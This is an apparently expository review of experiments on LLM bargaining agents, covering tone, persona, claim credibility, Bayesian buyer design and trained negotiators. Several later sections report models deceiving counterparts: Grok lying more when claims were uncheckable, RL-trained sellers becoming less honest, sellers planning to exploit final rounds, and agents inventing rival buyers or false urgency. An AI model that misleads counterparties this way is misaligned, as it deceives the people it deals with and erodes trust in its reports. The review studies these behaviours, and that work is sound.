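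Language doesn't affect every kind of bargain equally. In *The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), pairs of older GPT and Claude models played bargaining games in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. In one game, a proposer suggested how to divide a fixed sum, and a refusal left both players with nothing. Responders accepted 93.1% of proposals in English, 86.7% in Punjabi and 84.4% in Gujarati. Opening offers were also lower in Punjabi, averaging 38.0, compared with 43.3 in English. In a separate buying and selling game, language had no detectable effect on prices.

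Personas are harder to treat as a change of wording because they also affect an agent's offers. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, simulated a dispute in which a buyer first demanded a full refund from a seller with no assigned personality. Buyers told to be agreeable eventually gave up more than 40% of the refund, while disagreeable ones gave up less than 10% for most of the conversation. An evaluator who used such prompts to create a friendly and a hostile seller would therefore change the sellers' offers as well as their tone.

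In the sale of employees' belongings at Anthropic, items sold for about $6 more when the owner had asked for an aggressive seller. That difference can mislead, because those owners had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the sale price.

In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the offers the same and varied the model that received them. They trained two versions of each of four small models, one to favour logic and one to favour feelings, and showed both the same buyer offers. The versions that favoured feelings walked away from low offers more often. In a separate test with gambles, the researchers added each option's average payoff, which gave the models no new information because they could have calculated it from the odds already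 given. For Llama 3.1 8B, this addition changed 82.5% of the logic-oriented version's choices and 50.0% of the feeling-oriented version's.

### Where the findings conflict

Urgency made no difference in Liu's benchmark but had a large effect in the English and Korean sales, where agreement rose from 50.0% to 79.9% when Eom and Khandwekar told sellers "You need the cash quickly". These results are compatible because Liu's counterparties used urgent words while keeping to the same concession schedule, whereas the instruction about cash changed how the sellers bargained. A buyer who heard urgency from one of those sellers would have been right to expect a better price.

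The findings on warmth differ in a similar way. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), contestants wrote prompts for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the agents negotiated with one another about 120,000 times. Agents with warmer prompts closed more deals but got less from each one. Happy buyers in *Deal Me Maybe* also closed the most deals, but they got slightly larger discounts than neutral buyers did. Neither experiment held the offers fixed, and someone who writes a warm prompt may also tell the agent to compromise.

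Research on people is no more consistent. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, cite one experiment in which warmth led to worse economic results and another in which displays of positive emotion closed more deals and won concessions. They suggest testing the whole range by giving AI agents precise levels of warmth and dominance. This would show which personas do well, but a prompt that sets warmth at 50 out of 100 doesn't hold the agent's offers constant, so the results would combine the effects of tone and strategy.

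The largest effects of emotion and persona come from experiments in which the offers could also change. In Liu's benchmark, which controlled the offers, urgency and authority had almost no effect on breaches, and messages caused only small losses in *TERMS-Bench*. The experiments also used different models and measures, so this doesn't prove that tone has little effect on concessions. But the results for angry and happy agents are weak evidence of how a buyer would respond to tone alone.

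Models can also bargain badly without words. In one condition of *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), the two sides exchanged only numbers, and any price from $225,000 to $235,000 was acceptable to both. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini consistently settled at $225,000, while people settled around $230,000. A tone test should therefore include a version without messages, so that the evaluator doesn't blame the wording for concessions the model would have made anyway.

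### Checks on the wording

Before attributing a concession to tone, an evaluator should make the following checks.

1. Independent raters should judge the messages themselves, without knowing which tone the evaluator intended. Luca and colleagues had seven people do this, and report that the emotion they perceived matched the intended one in 72 to 86% of cases. Rating the prompts or testing the agent in small talk isn't enough. Han and colleagues found that differences in personality were clear in casual conversation but weaker in negotiation. If the test uses several levels of warmth, the raters should also judge the gaps between them, since Vaccaro and Curhan warn that going from 60 to 70 may not change behaviour as much as going from 70 to 80.

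2. The versions should have the same length and contain the same facts. When Eom and Khandwekar used a model to translate their listings, it added closing lines to 4 of the 12 Korean versions, such as an invitation to message the seller. They removed the lines because these would have made only the Korean listings sound warmer.

3. No version should leak information about the seller's limit. "I'd love you to have it" is friendlier than "It's available", but it also suggests that the seller is keen. The evaluator can show each version, without prices, to a separate group and ask them to guess the limit. Anger may shift these guesses however carefully the evaluator words it, so the buyer should know that a coin toss chose the tone.

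4. Each tone needs several paraphrases. Sinha and colleagues repeated their game of dividing a sum with three other versions of the prompt. The main differences between languages persisted, but proposers playing in Punjabi came out ahead in 70.8% of decided games under one version and in 52 to 57% under the others. The evaluator should also run identical wordings more than once. When Liu reran two models, their success rates varied with a standard deviation of up to 1.3 points, so for a single model, a one-point effect of urgency could easily be noise.

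5. The evaluator should report lost deals along with prices. In *Deal Me Maybe*, fearful buyers seem to do better than happy ones if we look only at completed deals, with discounts of 17.4% and 10.1%. If a lost deal counts as no discount, the averages are about 0.6% for fearful buyers and 2.9% for happy ones. Negotiations in which no acceptable deal exists need a separate score, because there the buyer is right to leave.

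## Experiments that change how credible a claim is and keep the wording fixed

An agent that ignored every message would pass a test of whether tone sways it. To rule this out, an evaluator can keep the seller's sentence the same and vary how credible it is. A buyer who responds to evidence will then pay after "I can't go lower" when the claim is credible and hold out when it isn't.

### Five ways to change a claim's credibility

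Suppose every high-cost seller in the camera market makes the claim and low-cost sellers bluff whenever they expect to gain from it. The buyer who values the camera at 100 should pay 85 if the claim's likelihood ratio is above 3.9.

| What the evaluator changes | Weak version (likelihood ratio) | Strong version (likelihood ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated bluff rate | 60% of low-cost sellers make the claim (1.7) | 10% make it (10) |
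| Cost of insisting | The talks collapse after 20% of claims (1) | They collapse after 60% (no upper limit) |
| Document | A dealer's letter that anyone can forge (1) | A letter that passes a check exposing 80% of forgeries (5) |
| Penalty for lying | Liars risk a fine of 40, and half escape it (1) | The fine is 60 (no upper limit) |
| Track record | 6 of the last 10 low-cost sellers bluffed (1.7) | 1 of the last 10 bluffed (6) |

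The risk that insisting will collapse the deal deters only the low-cost seller, who would otherwise accept 60. That seller gains 45 at a price of 85 and 20 at a price of 60, so bluffing stops being profitable once the risk of collapse exceeds 56%. A high-cost seller would refuse 60 anyway and loses nothing by taking the risk. A flat fee has the opposite effect. If insisting costs every seller 10, a low-cost seller still comes out ahead by bluffing, but a high-cost seller, who gains only 5 from the sale, would rather stay silent, so only bluffers would make the claim.

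When an experiment varies costs or penalties, the buyer also has to work out how sellers will respond to them, and may get this wrong without being credulous. Telling the buyer how often sellers bluff avoids the problem, because the buyer can use that rate directly in Bayes' rule, as the receiver does in *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026), a model of how senders manage their reputations.

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested a penalty for lying with agents running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Sellers made $4 on an honest high-quality item and $6 on a low-quality item that they passed off as high-quality. In one version of the market, buyers could rely only on ratings. In the other, a seller could also stake $8 on a claim of high quality, and a deceived buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake. A seller who stakes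 money on a false claim earns less on average than an honest high-quality seller if buyers challenge more than a quarter of such claims.

The stakes cut counterfeit sales from an average of 46 per run to 14, while total sales rose from 357 to 462. Buyers may have bought more because they found the claims more credible, but the goods had also improved, so the experiment doesn't isolate how buyers interpreted a claim.

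### When a missing document is evidence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that silence can be informative when a claim is easy to prove. Suppose five sellers hold written dealer offers of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, which they can show for free and can't forge. Buyers pay more to sellers with better offers, so the seller with 80 shows the letter. Buyers would then value a silent seller's offer at 55, the average of the remaining four, so the seller with 70 does better by showing the letter too. The same reasoning applies to 60 and then 50, which leaves only the seller with 40 with no reason to show the letter. Economists call this unraveling, and it means buyers should assume a silent seller has the worst offer.

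The possibility of proof also changes how credible a claim is without it. Suppose 10% of low-cost sellers bluff and none of them can produce a letter, while high-cost sellers who have a letter always show it.

| High-cost sellers who have a letter | Likelihood ratio of the claim without a letter | Probability of high cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.30 |
| All | 0 | 0 |

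The buyer should stop paying for an unsupported claim once more than about 61% of high-cost sellers could have proved it.

Unraveling fails when honest people have other reasons for silence. A high-cost seller who gains 5 from a sale at 85 won't spend 6 on an appraisal. Sometimes no evidence exists, as Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985, and the buyer can't tell a seller who has no letter from one who is hiding a bad one. Buyers may also infer too little from silence. In laboratory experiments that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, many participants weren't sceptical enough about information others had withheld.

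### MixTalk

Most real claims are made alongside others, some checkable and some not. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces MixTalk, a test that uses such mixtures. One language model, the sender, gets 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, each scored from 0 to 4. It chooses which facts to state, truthfully or not, and adds a short persuasive note. A second model, the receiver, then estimates the scores of all the facts.

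Half of the facts are checkable, and the receiver can make at most two to eight checks, depending on the version. Each check has a cost, and some are unreliable. The sender also pays for each fact it states, and it loses its whole reward for persuasion in a round if a fully reliable check contradicts one of its claims. Both models are given all these rules, including which facts the sender benefits from having the receiver overestimate.

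Five models played both roles against one another, with 90 rounds per pairing in each size of game. These are the receivers' results in the games with 12 facts. The last column gives the share of disbelieved claims that were true, weighted by importance and calculated from the published scores.

| Receiver | Accuracy | Cost of checking | Payoff | Disbelieved claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
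| GPT-5-mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 24% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 34% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 | 12% |

GPT-4.1-mini's estimates were as accurate as GPT-5-mini's, but it lost because it spent nearly four times as much on checking. Mahmud and colleagues, however, interpret its result as very poor strategic reasoning. Checks have limited value even for an ideal buyer. In the camera market with a 60% bluff rate, knowing the seller's cost for certain would raise the buyer's expected gain from 23.3 to 29.6, so a phone call to the dealer is worth at most 6.25. With a 10% bluff rate, the call is worth at most 4.7.

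Receivers hardly lowered their estimates of facts that the sender left out. One measure scored how far these estimates fell below what the receiver should have assumed at the outset. Scores were between 0.03 and 0.10 with 12 facts, and close to zero for Gemini, Kimi and GPT-4.1-mini with 24. The receivers may have made the same mistake as people in the disclosure experiments. Their estimates could also be reasonable, because senders had to give something up to state a fact and left out at least half of the facts, by weight, in the 24-fact game.

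Mahmud and colleagues also changed credibility directly, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. In one version, the sender could make any claim without penalty and nobody could check it. In another, the receiver learned the true value of every fact the sender mentioned. GPT-5-mini's estimates were most accurate when it learned the truth and least accurate when it couldn't check, and it wrongly rejected more true claims as credibility fell. But Grok also changed its messages, lying much more when its claims couldn't be checked and relying on omission when lying was impossible. To measure how the receiver adjusts, an evaluator would have to show it the same messages under each set of rules.

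Mahmud and colleagues did reuse messages when they tested a way of improving receivers without training them. For each round of the tournament, they found the receiver that had earned the most against that sender. They calculated how often these winners checked each kind of claim and how much they spent. They put these figures into Grok's prompt, with a spending cap 25% above the winners' average. The table shows the effect on Grok as a receiver, where regret is the gap between Grok and the best receiver in the tournament.

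| | 12 facts | 24 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | −3% | −19% |
| Payoff | +0.8% | +6.5% |
| Regret | −5% | −24% |

Accuracy didn't fall, so the method taught Grok to check more selectively, though not to judge uncheckable claims better. The guidance came from the same tournament as the messages Mahmud and colleagues reused for the test, so it might help less against new senders. Regret compares Grok only with other models, so a receiver that was far from ideal could still have zero regret.

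### Do models discount speakers with a motive?

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, varied the speaker's motive and kept the recommendation the same. The speaker was a stranger, neighbour, friend or lover, and stood to earn $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the listener followed the advice. Wu and colleagues compared the models' judgements with a rational model in which the speaker maximises

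λ × listener's gain + (1 − λ) × speaker's gain,

where λ runs from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). A camera seller has a λ close to zero.

Models without extended reasoning followed the rational pattern closely, with correlations above 0.78. Correlations were lower for reasoning models, at 0.32 to 0.72. When the recommendations came from 300 real sponsored advertisements on YouTube, the correlations fell below 0.2, although a prompt that drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives raised them substantially. A high correlation shows only that a model trusts the right speakers more, because a model that raised its estimate twice as far as it should for every speaker could still have a correlation of 1.

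Models may also follow advice they recognise as bad. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models tasks such as picking the best of four online listings when one was a scam, and had GPT-5 advise them. Advice meant to mislead lowered the models' success rates by an average of 41 percentage points, from a baseline of around 70%. Yet when asked to rate the advised actions, the models gave them negative scores on average when the advice was misleading and positive scores when it was helpful.

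That looks more like deference than credulity, whereas Shapira and colleagues' experiment on factual questions pointed towards credulity. But the ratings are averages, so the models may have mainly followed the bad advice they rated highly. The experiment was also small, with 24 tasks. Robinson and colleagues then added a program that used the models' ratings to estimate how useful the adviser was and decide when to follow it. This restored performance under misleading advice to the baseline and kept most of the benefit of good advice, so the ratings contained usable information.

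The opposite error also occurs. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), model-run customers could hire a model-run expert who knew more than they did about which treatment they needed. One kind of expert cared about the total benefit to both sides and charged prices that gave it no reason to cheat. Customers avoided this expert even though they would have gained by hiring it. Lore and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, cite studies that found both excessive trust and excessive caution in people.

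In the haggling experiments of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, GPT-5.2 rated how readily agents accepted claims they couldn't check, on a scale from 0 to 4 where 2 meant critical evaluation. Agents who didn't know the other side's limit scored 2.25 to 2.69 when the other side knew both limits, and 1.44 to 2.05 when neither side knew the other's. They were more trusting when the counterpart was better placed to exploit them. But the trusting agents still took most of the gains, so accepting a claim in conversation didn't necessarily lead to a worse deal.

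How much a buyer should discount a model's claim depends on how models behave as senders. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight models in the position of Sally, who wants to seem somewhat abler than she is. Rather than making the vague claims that theory predicts, the models tended to state the true number plus their bias, so a receiver who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the truth. With the largest bias, their messages carried about 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. Prompting the models to maximise their own payoff made little difference. A buyer who assumed that these messages were uninformative would have thrown away good evidence. However, Sally's interests partly match her employer's, so models might bluff more in the camera market.

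### Telling agents each other's limits

The evaluator can also remove the seller's claim and tell the agents the facts directly. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten models, each bargaining against a copy of itself. The agents were told either nothing about each other, only whether a worthwhile deal existed, or both sides' exact limits.

Knowing the exact limits often led to more agreements but less even ones. With four messages per negotiation, GPT-5.1 reached agreement 70% of the time when it knew only whether a deal was possible, and 93% of the time when it knew the exact limits. The evenness of those agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24, on a scale where 1 is an equal split. With six messages, GPT-6 Sol's overall score, which counts failed talks as zero, rose from 0.71 to 0.83.

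An uneven agreement can come from a reasonable concession. The final message could only accept or reject, so whoever moved first also made the last offer, and the other side was better off accepting any gain than ending with nothing. With two messages and exact limits, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the gains when they moved first and 0.4% when they moved second, almost exactly as theory predicts for agents who care only about their own gains.

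When Claude Sonnet 5 knew nothing about the other side, it tried to accept a price worse for it than no deal in 8.9% of negotiations. It never did so when it knew both sides' limits. These concessions were mistakes whatever it believed about the counterpart, because an agent always knew its own limit.

More information also made agents demand more. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, exact values led sellers to ask for more and most buyers to offer less. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 64% of the possible gains, down from 95%. Because Erdogan and colleagues informed both sides at once, their results combine the effects of one side's better beliefs and the other side's tougher demands. To measure how a buyer responds to credibility, the evaluator should inform only the buyer and keep the seller on a script.

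### Crossing credibility with tone

The most direct test varies both credibility and tone. The seller always says "I can't go lower". The evaluator tells the buyer that all high-cost sellers make this claim and that 10% or 60% of low-cost sellers do, depending on the condition. A coin toss decides whether the rest of the message is mild or harsh, and the buyer knows this. The buyer must then pay 85 or make a final offer of 60.

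At a bluff rate of 10%, the seller's cost is high with probability 0.81, and paying is worth 15 while a final offer is worth only 7.6. At a bluff rate of 60%, the probability falls to 0.42, and paying is still worth 15 but a final offer is worth 23.3. Holding out against a credible claim therefore loses the buyer 7.4, and paying after a weak one loses 8.3. Because these losses are similar, the test doesn't favour buyers who are generally soft or generally stubborn.

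| Buyer | 10%, mild | 10%, harsh | 60%, mild | 60%, harsh | Stated probability of high cost at 60%, harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal updater | pays | pays | holds | holds | 0.42 |
| Credulous | pays | pays | pays | pays | above 0.625 |
| Deferential | pays | pays | holds | pays | 0.42 |
| Treats harshness as evidence | pays | pays | holds | pays | above 0.625 |
| Follows tone alone | holds | pays | holds | pays | 0.42 |
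| Believes nobody | holds | holds | holds | holds | 0.30 |

The deferential buyer and the one who treats harshness as evidence behave the same way, so only their stated beliefs distinguish them. A buyer who pays in all four cases but puts the probability at 0.42 doesn't fit any row. That buyer may be planning badly, or giving in to the seller's insistence however polite it is.

Real agents will pay some of the time in every case, so the evaluator needs to estimate the interaction:

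[pay rate at 60%, harsh − pay rate at 60%, mild] − [pay rate at 10%, harsh − pay rate at 10%, mild].

Suppose an agent pays 20% of the time after a weak claim worded mildly and 50% after a weak claim worded harshly. When the claim is credible, it pays 90% of the time after mild wording and 92% after harsh wording. Harshness therefore raises the payment rate by 30 percentage points for weak claims and 2 points for credible ones. The interaction is the difference, 28 points, so harshness matters mainly when the evidence favours refusing to pay. With 100 separate negotiations for each combination, the standard error of the interaction is about 7.6 points.

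An ideal agent has an interaction of zero, but so do buyers who believe everyone, believe nobody or follow tone alone. The evaluator should therefore also report the effect of credibility when the tone is mild (70 points here, ideally 100) and the effect of tone when the claim is weak (30 points, ideally zero).

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, used a similar contrast in repeated games. They crossed a partner's last move with a message that stressed either mutual benefit or self-interest, and found that the effect of the message depended on the move. They measured how consistently small models stuck to one action, so the experiment is a precedent for the method but doesn't show how models concede.

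The interaction can also mislead because pay rates can't exceed 100%, so an agent that already pays 90% of the time has little room to respond to harshness. The evaluator can avoid this problem by testing more bluff rates and finding the rate at which the agent switches from paying to holding. An ideal buyer switches at 26% whatever the tone. If an agent switches at 26% with a mild seller and 45% with a harsh one, harshness affects its decision as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 45 ÷ 26, or about 1.7.

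Varying how much the buyer values the camera also works. A buyer who values it at v should pay if the probability of high cost is at least 25 ÷ (v − 60). With a bluff rate of 10%, the buyer should pay if v is about 91 or more, and with a bluff rate of 60%, if v is at least 120.

### Private beliefs and misunderstood rates

The evaluator should privately ask the buyer for its belief in two forms, "Of 100 sellers in this market who say they can't go lower, how many have a cost of 80?" and "How likely is it that this seller's cost is 80?" An agent that answers 42 to the first and 70% to the second can do the arithmetic but thinks this seller is an exception. If its answers differ in this way only when the seller is harsh, the tone has changed its belief.

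*Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) offers a way to summarise the answers in one number, α:

stated belief = (1 − α) × prior + α × Bayesian belief.

If the bluff rate is 10% and a buyer moves from 0.30 to 0.55 when the right answer is 0.81, their α is about 0.49. This buyer will hold out against a credible claim because they updated too little, even if they don't mind the tone. An α above 1 would indicate credulity.

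An agent could also easily misread the bluff rate, taking "60% of low-cost sellers make this claim" to mean "60% of these claims are false". A buyer who made this mistake would put the probability of high cost at 0.90 and 0.40 instead of 0.81 and 0.42, but would still make the right decision in all four cases. Adding a third bluff rate of 30% exposes the mistake. The correct probability is then 0.59, so the buyer should hold, but the confused buyer will put it at 0.70 and pay.

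Several other controls help to separate misunderstanding from credulity.

- The evaluator can replace percentages with counts, such as "all 30 high-cost sellers said this, and so did 42 of the 70 low-cost sellers". If the agent's answers improve, its problem was arithmetic.
- Reversing the description shouldn't matter. "40% of low-cost sellers admit that they could go lower" is equivalent to a bluff rate of 60% if the others all make the claim. An agent that responds differently may be reacting to the size of the number.
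- A bluff rate for bicycle sellers shouldn't affect what the agent pays for a camera.
- A computer can assign the claim to sellers at random, whatever their costs, and the evaluator can tell the buyer so. The probability of high cost should then stay at 0.30.

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, show that a control like the last one can work. In one-off games, their agents' choices depended on strings of numbers the agents had written, but not on random numbers the researchers had inserted in the same format.

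### Stated rates and track records

Giving an agent the bluff rate tests whether it can reason from a stated number. Buyers rarely have such a number, and Wu and colleagues found that performance fell with real advertisements, which suggests that success in a simplified scenario may not carry over. In a more realistic test, the buyer sees past sales and estimates the rate from them.

The ideal answer then changes, because a short record leaves the bluff rate uncertain. Suppose a buyer initially considers all bluff rates equally likely and sees that 1 of 10 low-cost sellers bluffed. The best estimate of the rate is 2/12, or 17%, and the probability of high cost after a claim is 0.72. With 10 bluffs among 100 low-cost sellers, it is 0.80. An evaluator who expected 0.81 in both cases would mistake proper caution for a failure to learn. Running both tests on the same agent helps locate the problem,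 since an agent that does well with stated rates but badly with records probably has trouble learning from the records.

A record of an individual seller's honesty is less reliable than a record of the market, because the seller can build it up to exploit it. When Lei and colleagues probed the intentions of sellers who faced only ratings, every seller planned to take advantage of the final rounds. The same record should therefore count for less as those rounds approach.

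When buyers learn from their own purchases, a buyer who pays 85 never finds out whether the claim was a bluff, while one who makes a final offer of 60 learns the seller's cost from the reply. A buyer who starts out too trusting could therefore keep paying 85 indefinitely without seeing any evidence of the mistake. In a long series of sales, even an ideal buyer will sometimes offer 60 when the claim is probably true, to learn how often sellers bluff. The evaluator should either reveal each seller's cost after every sale or include the value of this information in the ideal buyer's calculations.

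## How agents that reward unverifiable insistence are exploited

If a buyer always pays 85 to sellers who say "I can't go lower", low-cost sellers learn to say it too. The claim gradually stops being evidence of a high cost, and the buyer loses the reason to pay for it.

### A good concession can be part of a bad policy

If a fraction x of low-cost sellers bluff and every high-cost seller insists, a buyer who pays 85 to everyone who insists and offers 60 to everyone else earns, on average,

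15 × (0.3 + 0.7x) + 40 × 0.7 × (1 − x) = 32.5 − 17.5x.

A buyer who always makes a final offer of 60 earns 28 whatever x is.

| Low-cost sellers who bluff | Pays everyone who insists | Never pays 85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.5 | 28 |
| 10% | 30.8 | 28 |
| 26% | 28.0 | 28 |
| 50% | 23.8 | 28 |
| 100% | 15.0 | 28 |

Every payment is a warranted concession with zero regret until the bluff rate passes 26%. An evaluator who scored the buyer against sellers with a fixed bluff rate of 10% would therefore find no mistakes. But once sellers have adapted to the buyer, the same policy earns 15, barely half of what plain refusal earns. The evaluator also needs to measure what the policy earns after sellers have found their best reply to it.

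Someone who buys one camera in ten years can ignore how a concession affects later bargaining, because no seller will ever learn how that person bargains. A language model that bargains for a million owners has to consider it, because its copies respond in much the same way and a seller who finds a sentence that works on one can use it on the rest. A warranted concession helps an owner today but encourages bluffs that later harm all the owners.

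So far, a low-cost seller whose bluff fails has still been able to take the 60. Suppose instead that such a seller loses the sale 20% of the time, perhaps because the buyer has left. Holding out against a bluffer is now worth only 32 to the buyer, so the buyer is indifferent when

15 = 32 × (1 − p), or p = 0.53,

which corresponds to a bluff rate of about 38%. A low-cost seller gets 20 by admitting that 60 is acceptable. If the buyer pays with probability q, bluffing is worth 45q + 16(1 − q), and the two are equal at q = 4/29, or about 14%. In equilibrium, then, 38% of low-cost sellers bluff, the buyer pays 14% of those who insist, and the buyer earns about 25.9.

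That is less than 28, even though bluffing has become riskier. The buyer would do better by committing never to pay. Sellers who knew this would compare 16 with 20 and stop bluffing, and the buyer would earn the full 28. But the commitment is hard to keep. Once nobody bluffs, everyone who insists really does have a high cost, so each refusal loses the buyer 15 and an honest seller 5. A buyer who reconsiders case by case will start paying again, and sellers will go back to bluffing.

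A less rigid commitment does slightly better. If the buyer pays a random 13% of insistent sellers and everyone knows it, low-cost sellers earn 19.8 on average by bluffing and 20 by being honest, so they stay honest and the buyer earns about 28.6. This buyer would score poorly if each move were judged separately, because it refuses 87% of insistent sellers with a regret of 15 each time, but those refusals keep the low-cost sellers honest.

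High-cost sellers, who make up 30% of all sellers, do badly when the buyer commits to a rule. They never sell under complete refusal, and they sell only 13% of the time under the random rule. They do little better in the equilibrium without commitment, where they sell 14% of the time. That equilibrium is also wasteful. Compared with complete refusal, it adds about four sales by high-cost sellers per 100 negotiations but loses four to five sales by low-cost sellers, which are worth three times as much to the buyer and seller combined.

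### Haggling models that did better by knowing less

Miceli-Barone and colleagues came close to testing this argument experimentally when they trained sellers against a buyer that didn't adapt. They first measured how untrained models bargained, and those results are easy to misread.

Five models haggled with copies of themselves over ten cheap goods, such as soap and tinned tuna. The buyer's price limit was always above the seller's. In each round, both sides named a price and sent a message. Once the buyer's price reached the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. In the first condition, both sides were told both limits. In the second, only the seller was told both, and in the third, only the buyer was. In the fourth, each side was told its own limit and the range from which the computer had drawn the other's. Each model played 80 negotiations per condition, 320 in total, and at least 97.5%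 of them ended in a deal.

The table sets these results beside GPT-5.2's credulity ratings, in which 2 stands for critical evaluation and 3 for a tendency to trust.

| Model | Uninformed buyer's share of the gains | Uninformed seller's share of the gains | Credulity rating, buyer / seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% | 2.58 / 2.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% | 2.28 / 2.61 |
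| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% | 2.25 / 2.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% | 2.31 / 2.51 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% | 2.48 / 2.69 |

When both sides knew both limits, buyers took between 50% and 56% of the gains. When only one side knew both limits, GPT-5.2 gave that side average honesty scores between 1.01 and 1.26, where 1 means misleading without strictly lying. The uninformed agents were rated mildly trusting, but they came out ahead.

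The better explanation Miceli-Barone and colleagues give for the uneven prices is that the informed side moved towards an extreme opening price. Elsewhere they say that credulous agents made concessions to deceptive ones, but the paper's own figures show the reverse.

A crude rule based on that explanation roughly reproduces the results, even if neither side believes anything the other says. Under this rule, each side opens at the best price it can't rule out, and both then concede at the same speed. The rice seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00. If both limits are at their averages, $1.65 and $2.55, a seller who knows the buyer's limit opens at $2.55, while a buyer who knows only the seller's range opens at $1.20. They meet at about $1.88, and the buyer gets 75% of the gains. If both know each other's limits, or neither does, they meet at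 $2.10 and split the gains evenly.

The judge in this experiment rated "credulity" from the agents' conduct, and nobody asked the agents what they thought the other side's limit was, so the score shouldn't be read as a measure of excess belief. The scale also mixes trust with generosity, since its top score goes to an agent that is "very trusting and helpful". A buyer who replied pleasantly and kept bidding low could easily score 3. The side that gave way knew the other's limit exactly, so credulity about that limit can't explain its concessions. It may have been deferring, planning badly or guessing that the other side would never move. Asking the uninformed buyer for a private estimate of the seller's limit before and after each claim would measure credulity directly. For rice, that estimate should start at $1.65.

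### Training against a buyer who doesn't adapt

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, against an untrained counterpart. Its reward was its share of the gains, or zero if there was no deal. They used two training algorithms and tested the result of each under the same condition as in training, where the trained side knew both sides' limits.

A trained buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits, and its honesty rating fell by 0.35. Trained sellers raised the price by 35% or 47% of the gap, depending on the algorithm, and their honesty ratings fell by 0.44 and 0.72. The more aggressive seller's average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer, which had been keeping 63% of the gains, now made a small loss on average. As a result, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell by 28 percentage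 points.

The camera example predicts this result for a buyer whose replies stay fixed while the seller learns, but the result is weaker evidence about lying. The reward depended only on prices, and the judge saw the prices along with the words, so some of the fall in honesty ratings may be a reaction to outrageous offers. Training clearly taught the sellers to push, but the experiment doesn't establish that their claims persuaded the buyer.

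When one shared model learned both roles by playing against itself, prices moved towards the seller instead of settling at an even split, and deals became rarer. In one of these tests, total gains fell from 90% to 83% of what was available.

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters that often gave in at the first resistance. Before training, it bid for an item listed at $275, opened at its own target of $209 and ended up paying the full $275. In a game where hats and balls were worth 5 each to it and books were worth nothing, it once responded to resistance by settling for a single book. Both concessions left it with a score of zero, so no belief about the counterpart could justify them.

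The SocialRL method rewarded the model only for the final result, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the Craigslist haggling game, the model's average score rose from 0.32 to 0.58, after a first stage in which it imitated examples. The share of its messages containing firm language rose from 3% to 23%, although the method did not reward such language directly. By a stricter count, explicit phrases such as "final offer" reached 13.3%.

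The phrases may not have helped much. The trained buyer also opened lower, at the equivalent of about $111 instead of $212 for the $275 item, and conceded more slowly. In the game with hats and books, training raised the score from 0.58 to 0.66, while the share of messages with firm language stayed at 2%.

Firm language loses value as evidence when trained agents use it routinely, whether or not it works. Suppose buyers at a real limit use it in 30% of messages. Its likelihood ratio is 10 if buyers who are not at their limit use it in 3% of messages, but only 1.3 if they use it in 23%.

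*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a trained 30-billion-parameter negotiator that moved from naive bargaining to verbal persuasion and captured more than twice the share of the gains that much bigger models did, including GPT-5.4. A buyer's agent that copes with today's general-purpose models may soon face counterparts trained like this one.

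### Invented buyers and invented limits

Some models already make up outside options. In the house-sale negotiations in *LLM Rationalis?*, o4-mini invented an alternative deal in 7% of cases and GPT-4.1-nano in 5%, compared with 3% for people. The models did this more often when they had no details about the house or its neighbours, so they may invent deals partly because they lack real arguments.

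Those models are old. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, in 11,200 negotiations. The agents did threaten to go to other buyers who didn't exist, but rarely. They used baseless urgency of any kind on the counterpart in 0.2% of cases when they worked alone and 0.9% when they could consult a simulated user.

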